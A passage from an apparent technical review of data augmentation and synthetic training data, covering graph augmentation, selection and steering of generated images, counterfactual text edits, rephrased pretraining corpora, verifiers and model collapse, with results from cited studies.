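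Wang and colleagues therefore address the label problem directly by requiring the worst-case distributions of any two classes to stay at least δ apart. Users still have to choose δ, and the paper suggests tuning it on a validation domain.

A further option is to limit changes to the predictive part of an input and leave the rest free. Sui, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift*, do this for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds. Certain groups of atoms largely determine its chemical properties, and the scaffold that holds them is often irrelevant. Sui and colleagues state two principles:

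- The environment, meaning the irrelevant part, should differ from anything in the training data.
- The stable features, meaning the predictive part, should stay as they were.

One method trains a network to estimate how stable each node and edge is, as a score s between 0 and 1. A second network searches for the worst case by giving each one a weight a, also between 0 and 1. The final weight is s + (1 − s)·a. If the second network gives two edges a = 0.2, an edge with s = 0.9 keeps a final weight of 0.92, while one with s = 0.1 drops to 0.28.

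The table compares this method with plain training and with random removal of edges. Each test set contains environments absent from the training data, and all scores are percentages.

| Task | Plain training | Random edge removal | Search with stable features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, new base | 68.7 | 45.1 | 73.6 |
| Coloured digits as graphs | 28.6 | 22.7 | 36.4 |
| Molecules entering the brain, new scaffolds | 68.1 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
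| Molecules active against HIV, new scaffolds | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

The gains on molecules, 2.7 and 1.6 points, are similar to the standard deviation between runs, which was about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The full method did better than both searching without protecting the stable features and replacing the search with random changes.

Sui and colleagues also measured how far the augmented graphs were from the training and test graphs, on a scale from 0 (the two distributions can produce the same graphs) to 1 (they have none in common). For the molecules in the third row, the training and test sets were 0.42 apart. Random edge removal produced graphs that were 0.76 from the training set and 0.74 from the test set. The new method's graphs were closer to both, at 0.42 from the training set and 0.39 from the test set. Moving further from the training data therefore helps only if the change is of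 the right kind.

The method has to learn from the training data which features are stable, and the user must choose roughly what share of each graph to protect. The best share was between 30% and 80% on two datasets but between 10% and 30% on another. The method also can't build a scaffold that is missing from the training set, because the weights only weaken existing nodes and edges.

### When random augmentations interfere

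A worst-case search takes extra passes through the network for every altered example. Random augmentation doesn't need them, but its variety may explain the interference Cho and Chunara found between augmentations. Two versions of the same photograph can require opposite changes to the same parameter.

One experiment trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees and then retrained it on digits at another angle. Accuracy on the original angle was still 96.5% when the two angles differed by 20 degrees, but it was 79.7% when they differed by 40 degrees and 25.2% when they differed by 90. The share of parameters whose gradients had opposite signs for the two angles rose from 26% to 34% over the full range of differences. This is an extreme test because ordinary random augmentation mixes the angles throughout training instead of presenting them one after the other.

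To fix this, they save a copy of the network's parameters at regular intervals. After a set number of training steps, they find the 80% of parameters that have changed most since the last copy and replace each with the average of its old and new values. For example, a parameter that has moved from 1.0 to 1.4 goes back to 1.2. The table shows average accuracy on new domains, in per cent, for networks trained on one domain.

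| Benchmark | No augmentation | RandAugment | RandAugment with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 49.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| PACS (photographs to art, cartoons and sketches) | 46.4 | 49.5 | 58.4 |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 53.9 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 76.9 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 20.6 | 23.2 | 26.1 |

RandAugment alone was worse than no augmentation on two of the five benchmarks, but with averaging it was better on both. On the digits, even RandAugment alone did much better than the search by Qiao and colleagues, which scored 59.5% in the same comparison.

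The results are weaker evidence for the explanation, because averaging parameters over training might improve a network for other reasons, and the main comparison doesn't include a network with averaging but no augmentation. Averaging all the parameters, instead of the 80% that had changed most, gave 77.8% on the digits, so the selection added only about a point. Cho and Chunara say it is unclear why the size of the change is a good criterion.

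### Choosing from a generator's output

Generators can supply far more examples than anyone needs, so researchers can keep only the useful ones. According to *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026), most earlier work instead tried to improve the generation, for instance by fine-tuning the generator or writing better prompts. An obvious selection rule is to keep the images closest to the real ones. Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, asked which kind of closeness matters.

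The setting is linear regression with p features, where real and synthetic labels follow the same linear rule plus noise of variance σ². The synthetic inputs may differ from the real ones in their mean (the centre of the cloud of points) and covariance (the cloud's shape). The test data have the same distribution as the real data.

With enough real data, a shift in the mean does not affect the error in the limit of many features and examples. The table illustrates the formulas by giving the excess risk for 600 features, σ² = 1 and clouds that both have variance 1 in every direction. Both means are far from the origin, with an average squared value of 4 per feature.

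| Training data | Means in the same direction | Means at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 synthetic | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1,200 real and 1,200 synthetic | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With 1,200 real examples alone, the excess risk would be 1.

The mean stops mattering because the real examples determine the prediction at their centre. The noise in 1,200 labels averages out there, leaving an error of at most about 1/1,200. Distant synthetic examples can't increase this error, since their labels follow the same rule. If all the examples are synthetic, the model has to extrapolate to the real centre, and small errors in its parameters affect the prediction more as the distance grows.

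Averaging doesn't help in the same way with the shape of the cloud. To learn how the label depends on a feature, a model needs examples in which that feature varies. When there are more examples than features, the excess risk is approximately

(σ²/n) · Σ 1/(α₁λᵢ + α₂),

where n is the total number of examples and the λᵢ compare the synthetic variance with the real variance in each direction. The numbers α₁ and α₂ add up to 1 − p/n, and a further equation determines how they divide that sum. If every λᵢ is 1, the risk is 0.33, as in the table. If the synthetic variance is a tenth of the real one in half of the directions and 1.9 times the real one in the other half, the risk rises to 0.43.

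Rezaei and colleagues prove that, if the λᵢ have a fixed sum, the risk is lowest when they are all equal, meaning the synthetic cloud has the same shape as the real one. Increasing the synthetic variance in every direction lowers the risk further. For models with more features than examples, their proof covers only real data that vary equally in all directions.

A large distribution gap therefore does not have to be harmful. When the means are at right angles, the two clouds in the example hardly overlap, so their total variation distance is almost 1 and a bound based on that distance puts no limit on the error. Yet the synthetic examples cut the excess risk from 1 to 0.33.

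This assumes that the labels follow the same rule everywhere. Rezaei and colleagues analyse one class at a time and ignore how classes interact. In the earlier example of a rare class, a generator that centred the class on 1 instead of 2 moved the decision boundary to a worse place, because it changed which class was more likely at a given input.

### Matching the covariance

Their selection method uses CLIP features reduced to 32 dimensions. For each class, it starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the generated image that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real images. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 200 real images per CIFAR-10 class and 800 more per class, chosen from 10,000 generated ones. The table shows test accuracy (%) after training from scratch, for this test and a similar one on 100 ImageNet classes.

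| Dataset and generators | Real only | Random choice | Nearest to the real mean | Covariance matching | Extra real images instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, low-variety GANs | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, text-to-image | 44.4 | 51.3 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| ImageNet-100, low-variety GANs | 40.8 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet-100, text-to-image | 40.8 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 62.7 |

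With the GANs, choosing the images nearest to the real mean was hardly better than choosing at random, as the theory suggests. But the researchers had deliberately restricted the variety of these GANs' images, which favours a method that restores it. With text-to-image generators, choosing by the mean helped, and on ImageNet-100 it slightly outperformed covariance matching. Another method, which groups the generated images into clusters and keeps those nearest to real images, was within 1.2 points of covariance matching in all four rows. Covariance matching is about as good as the best alternatives, and it has a clearer justification.

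### Steering a generator towards hard examples

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, make the generator produce examples that are hard for the classifier, instead of discarding most of the generator's output. They train the classifier on synthetic images until its accuracy on real validation images stops rising. Then they generate new images that the classifier is uncertain about, add them to the training set and continue training.

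The method measures the classifier's uncertainty by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p·ln p. With two classes, H is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.06 for a 99–1 prediction. At each step of the diffusion model, the method estimates the finished image, calculates how H changes with the image, and nudges the image towards a higher H. A coefficient ω sets the strength of the nudge.

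Entropy differs from the loss that Volpi and colleagues maximise. An image labelled "dot" that the classifier confidently classifies as a cross has a very high loss but a low entropy. Entropy guidance therefore steers examples towards the classifier's current boundary, while maximising the loss can push them past it. Suppose the classifier's boundary on the sheet of paper is at 4.4 cm instead of the correct 5 cm. Steering the generator towards 4.4 cm gives correct and useful examples when it makes dots, but wrongly labelled ones when it makes crosses, unless the generator's learned distribution of crosses keeps them out of the dot region.

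On ImageNet, 640,000 images generated this way gave higher accuracy than 13 million generated in advance. The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a longer run, training on real images, and the best earlier result for purely synthetic training.

| Training images | ImageNet | Sketches | Art and other renditions | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
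| 64 million synthetic, made in advance | 54.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
| 9.1 million synthetic, steered | 55.1 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Steering greatly reduced the data needed but did little to close the gap with real photographs. The synthetic images did better than real ones only on sketches and renditions, perhaps because the text-to-image generator had learned from many pictures in those styles. The method also relied on real data, using ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation images to decide when to generate more.

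Too much steering lowered accuracy, and so did generating up to 2.4 million images and keeping only the 130,000 with the highest entropy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that such extreme selection picks harmful outliers. Entropy is high whenever the classifier is undecided, whether the image is instructive or too distorted to have a right answer. Their theory for linear classifiers also predicts that selection becomes harmful beyond a certain point, even when every label is correct.

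An image's difficulty for the classifier also changes during training. Images that the classifier misclassified when they were added to the training set had often been easier for it earlier. Selecting images only once, before training, would miss these, which is a reason to generate them in stages.

### Generators that make easy examples

Without steering, a generator tends to produce typical members of a class. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied this with 362 photographs of simulated injuries, taken to train rescue robots. They used seven generation methods, including GPT image generation and several versions of Stable Diffusion, to enlarge the training set to 2,000 images per class. None of the methods consistently beat AugMix, which blends randomly transformed versions of a real image.

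They then picked about 50 good images from each of five methods and used them to test classifiers trained on real images with AugMix. The classifiers' recall (the share of each class that they recognised, averaged over classes) was between 11% and 45% higher on these synthetic images than on comparable real ones. The generated wounds were often unrealistically clean and well lit, and such examples add little to what a classifier has already learned.

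Results for individual injuries varied widely. When the researchers trained the whole network instead of only a small classifier on top of a fixed one, one method that generates variations on a reference image had recall 32.6 points higher than AugMix on head injuries but 4.2 points lower on leg injuries. Each test set contained only about 30% of the photographs, so chance probably explains part of this variation. Results were similar in a larger test on photographs of welds, where AugMix reached a recall of 80.5% and the five generation methods scored between 75.4% and 77.8%.

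On the injury photographs, methods whose images lay closer to the real ones in feature space tended to help more. This seems to conflict with the finding that a large gap can be harmless, but the most distant methods also produced blurred images and images that no longer matched the injury, which breaks the assumption that real and synthetic labels follow the same rule. Distance was measured with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is affected by any difference between two distributions, so it can't distinguish a harmless shift in the mean from a harmful change in shape or content.

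## Generated text for language models

Text has no transformation as safe as mirroring a photograph, which moves most of the pixels but usually doesn't change the label. Deleting "not" from "the drug is not safe" reverses its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms is risky because many words have several senses, so a river's "bank" could become a "lender". Text also has no equivalent of tilting a picture by two degrees, because a word is either in the sentence or not.

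### Edits meant to keep the label

In *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021) tested ten augmentation methods on 11 language tasks. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, and only ten labelled examples per class. Some methods inserted, deleted or swapped random words. One translated each text into another language and back, and another applied mixup to the model's internal features.

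No method was best on every task. Translating text into another language and back raised accuracy on news topics from 78.8% to 80.1%, and replacing uninformative words raised accuracy on a set of online questions from 56.6% to 59.3%. But on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, all ten methods lowered the score, from 12.9 without augmentation to between 1.4 and 12.4. This score measures correlation with the correct answers, and guessing gets 0 while a perfect model gets 100.

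This is probably because most of these methods try to preserve meaning, not grammar. Deleting "on" from "she put the book on the table" leaves the meaning clear, but the program then adds an ungrammatical sentence labelled "grammatical" to the training data. All ten methods also lowered accuracy at recognising whether two questions mean the same thing, from 63.9% to between 57.5% and 63.0%. The results varied widely between the three random training samples, so any single drop may be due to chance.

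### Edits meant to change the label

Another approach, counterfactual augmentation, changes the label on purpose. A person edits a text just enough for a different label to apply, and the training set includes both versions. By contrast, the counterfactual X-rays described earlier keep the diagnosis and change the scanner. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, report that models trained on counterfactually edited text appear to rely less on irrelevant words and do better on text from new sources.

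The edits can also teach a model to ignore words that matter. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example whose premise mentions two children eating pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it, and changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction. Within this pair, every other word in the hypothesis occurs with both labels, so only the verb predicts the label. That is desirable for irrelevant words, but the model may also learn to ignore "two", even though the number would decide the label if another hypothesis mentioned three children.

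Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with spurious features and robust ones, whose relation to the label is stable. Editing all the robust features removes the model's reliance on the spurious ones. If the edits cover only some robust features, the model treats the rest as spurious too. When the robust and spurious features are equally strong, the calculated error relative to the ideal robust model is 0.17 without augmentation. It is 0.30 if the edited features carry a quarter of the robust signal, 0.06 if they carry four fifths and zero if they carry all of it.

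They then trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 700 ordinary examples and 700 edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. The table shows accuracy (%) on different kinds of edit.

| Training set | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| With insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
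| With replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| With replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on other insertions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. In a second task, which involved answering yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples for that task were edited texts, so the model still trained on many ordinary ones.

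With the number of examples fixed, covering more kinds of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources. But people asked to make minimal edits tend to repeat the same few kinds. The edited data beat ordinary data on text from other sources only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. The editors also seem to have often used "not" to create contradictions, which strengthened a shortcut that models already used, treating negative words as a sign of contradiction. On a test where a negative word appears without a contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

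### Counterexamples to a shortcut

A developer who knows the shortcut can add examples on which it fails. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested how many of these examples a model needs, using sequences of ten numbers in place of sentences. Under the hardest of their four rules, the label is 1 if the same number appears twice in a row. In the original 200,000 training sequences, the number 2 appeared in every sequence labelled 1 and in no others, so a network could label every one correctly by checking for a 2.

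They added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds:

- a sequence that satisfies the rule but contains no 2, labelled 1;
- a sequence that contains a 2 but breaks the rule, labelled 0.

Across 1,191 training runs, counterexamples often made the network worse until enough of them were added. Adding up to about 2,000 of the first kind, or 1% of the training set, raised accuracy on sequences of that kind, but accuracy stagnated or fell on sequences with only a 2 and on those with neither feature. This would happen if the network still relied only on whether a 2 was present and had become more likely to answer 1 when it was absent. With more counterexamples, accuracy rose on all types of sequence together, which a network that relies only on the presence of a 2 can't achieve.

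The second kind of counterexample taught networks to stop using the shortcut, but often didn't teach them the harder rules in its place. For the hardest rule, no amount of one kind helped when the other was almost absent. Networks needed very few counterexamples to learn an easy rule, that the sequence contains a 1.

Many models predict that a hypothesis follows from a premise if most of its words appear in the premise. A program can generate any number of pairs that share every word but differ in meaning, such as "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man". Pairs that mean the same but share few words usually need a human writer. A test made only of the first kind of pair will therefore overstate the improvement from augmentation.

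These networks were small and not pretrained, and each task had a single rule and a single shortcut. The 1% threshold is therefore not a guide for a modern language model, which has learned many features of language before it sees the added examples.

### Rephrased documents and text written from scratch

Language models now generate much of the added text, and developers use it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining text has no separate label to preserve, but generated text can still contain false statements or repeat the same few patterns.

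Developers generate training text in two main ways. In rephrasing, a generator rewrites a real document, so most of the content comes from that document. In writing from scratch, the generator gets only a topic or an outline, so the content comes from what it learned in its own training.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared the two by training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A generator with 7 billion parameters either rephrased web pages or wrote textbook chapters from scratch. They measured the average prediction loss on varied collections of human-written text. The table summarises the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

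| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased only | No significant improvement |
| One third rephrased | Same loss 5–10 times faster at large data budgets |
| Two thirds rephrased | About the same as with one third |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One third textbooks | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Higher loss |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. The best share of generated textbooks was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale. High shares of generated text also worked less well for larger models than for smaller ones. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as the baseline, so rephrasing may have helped partly by cleaning up bad pages, which a filter can also do.

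Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline, a filtered web collection called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM gave an average of 13.8, and training on another filtered collection gave 11.8. They then rewrote pages from the second collection in four formats.

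| Format | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

In every format, mixing rephrased text with original text worked better than using rephrased text alone. But even alone, each rephrased version beat the pages it was made from. An equal mix of high-quality pages and rephrased low-quality pages also beat the high-quality pages alone, by 13.0 to 11.8.

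With a better generator, scores beat DCLM at every share of rephrased text from 10% to 90% and peaked at 16.8 with a share of 60–80%, far above the 30% found by Kang and colleagues. The two studies used different web text and measures. Many of the benchmarks consist of questions, which the rephrased text resembles, so they favour a higher share. Scores rose most for answering questions about a passage and fell for common-sense completion of everyday descriptions. Kang and colleagues measured the model's loss on ordinary prose, which would show that weakness more clearly.

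In runs of about a trillion tokens, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of generated text was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, though it compared only a few shares. As with images, developers still have to find the best amount by trial.

A larger generator didn't reliably help. Kang and colleagues found that text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion and at least as good as text from one with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues saw little or no gain beyond 1 billion parameters for most formats.

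### Training on generated text alone

*It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully generated training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. It contains questions, answers, reasoning and exercises, based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH scored 16–17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tasks, and 11–14 points higher on open-ended tasks, than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents. The comparison models had also received a short second stage of training on conversations and multiple-choice questions, because they couldn't produce valid answers without it.

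Wikipedia isn't the only source of what this model learned, because a much larger language model wrote examples for training the generators, which had been pretrained on other text. The comparison also depends on the test. In an experiment by Niklaus and colleagues, a 2025 release of SYNTH scored 10.0, below DCLM's 13.8. *It's All Training* reports that its models lag well behind a similar-sized competitor on benchmarks that test broad knowledge of the web, and attributes this to the limited set of source articles.

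When real text is limited, the usual alternative to generating more is to train on the same text several times. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models with 0.4 to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text usually recommended for their size. They rewarded their generators for text that was high in quality, faithful to the source and helpful to the model being trained. The generated text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repetition. For the two larger models, training on generated text also beat training on an equivalent amount of fresh real text.

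### What a verifier can remove

Developers often check generated examples and discard the bad ones. A program can check a generated answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or run generated code on tests. Such a verifier doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows how much checking generated answers can matter. The researchers trained a network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, and its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases. But the candidate the network rated most probable was right only 19% of the time, so the network couldn't identify its own good answers. A new network trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original.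 When a perfect verifier selected the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

Their theory gives the accuracy that a verifier needs in an idealised problem with two classes and unlimited generated data. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct example, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds if most of the surviving labels are correct:

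(1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If 60% of the labels are wrong, a classifier trained without a verifier learns the opposite of the correct rule. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 36 correct and 18 wrong out of every 100, so the classifier learns the correct rule. The same verifier is good enough as long as fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong.

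The threshold isn't exact outside this setting. In the eigenvalue experiment, networks trained on ten million examples outperformed the original once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, only about a third of the remaining answers were then right. That may have been enough because wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, while a two-class problem has only one possible wrong label per example. With finite data, a weak verifier can also work best at a moderate scale. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than using more.

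A better model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to summarise news articles. They improved on the original model by training on the summaries that Llama 2 rated most probable. Using Llama 3 to select the summaries worked no better than selecting them at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2.

### What it leaves in place

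A verifier that examines one text at a time can't detect a lack of variety, so it would pass a thousand correct solutions to nearly the same problem. Niklaus and colleagues found a related problem when they compared two small generators on rewriting pages as mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the required format in all 1,000 sampled texts, while only 68% of SmolLM2's texts contained a complete solution. A check on format would have favoured Qwen 3, but SmolLM2's output was better training data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 texts opened with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

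Checking generated examples can even reduce their variety. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. A verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of each batch. The images became much sharper, but their quality levelled off below that of a generator trained on all 60,000 digits, partly because the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly.

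Yi and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that repeated training on verified output moves the model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value of a parameter is 1 and the verifier's estimate is 1.2. A model that starts at 1.5 improves as it approaches 1.2, while one that starts at 1.1 gets worse. A biased verifier can therefore improve a model that is less accurate than the verifier but harm one that is more accurate. The theorem assumes that the number of verified examples grows from round to round. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in practice. When every round used the same number of examples, training improved the model at first and then degraded it, despite filtering. Increasing the number each round made training more resistant to this decline.

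### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline in quality when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Researchers' definitions range from any loss of accuracy to an error that grows without limit. In the classic case, newly generated data replaces all the training data in every round.

In the earlier example, the estimated average height of 100 plants has a typical error of 1 cm. Suppose the real heights are replaced with 100 new ones, generated around that estimate with the correct spread, and the average is estimated again. Each time this is repeated from the latest estimate, it adds an independent error of the same typical size. After nine rounds, the expected squared error is 10 cm² instead of 1 cm².

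If every sample stays in the training set, the t-th sample changes the overall average by only 1/t of its own error. The expected squared error after nine generated rounds is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55,

and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) derives the same contrast for linear regression, where the error grows steadily if new data replace the old but stays bounded if they accumulate. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result to inputs that differ between rounds.

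Rare content is especially likely to be lost. If a word makes up 1% of a text, a random sample of 100 words misses it 37% of the time. A generator that reproduces the frequencies in a sample without the word will never produce it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a training loop with no real data eventually produces a single outcome. Settings that make a generator favour its most probable words also remove rare content.

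Mixing in real data prevents or limits the decline in many kinds of model, according to the literature summarised in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). The real data doesn't make the generated data informative, however. In the plant example, accumulation keeps the error bounded but higher than with the real sample alone. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that retraining can't improve a model without a continuing supply of real data, though it notes that human feedback can also bring in new information.

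Pretraining on rephrased documents differs from this loop because each text starts from a real source and usually passes through a generator only once. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text. Their textbook mixtures showed some of the predicted losses, but text written from scratch may also do worse because it covers less of what people write about. They tested a single round, so their results don't show what would happen if each new model wrote the training text for the next.
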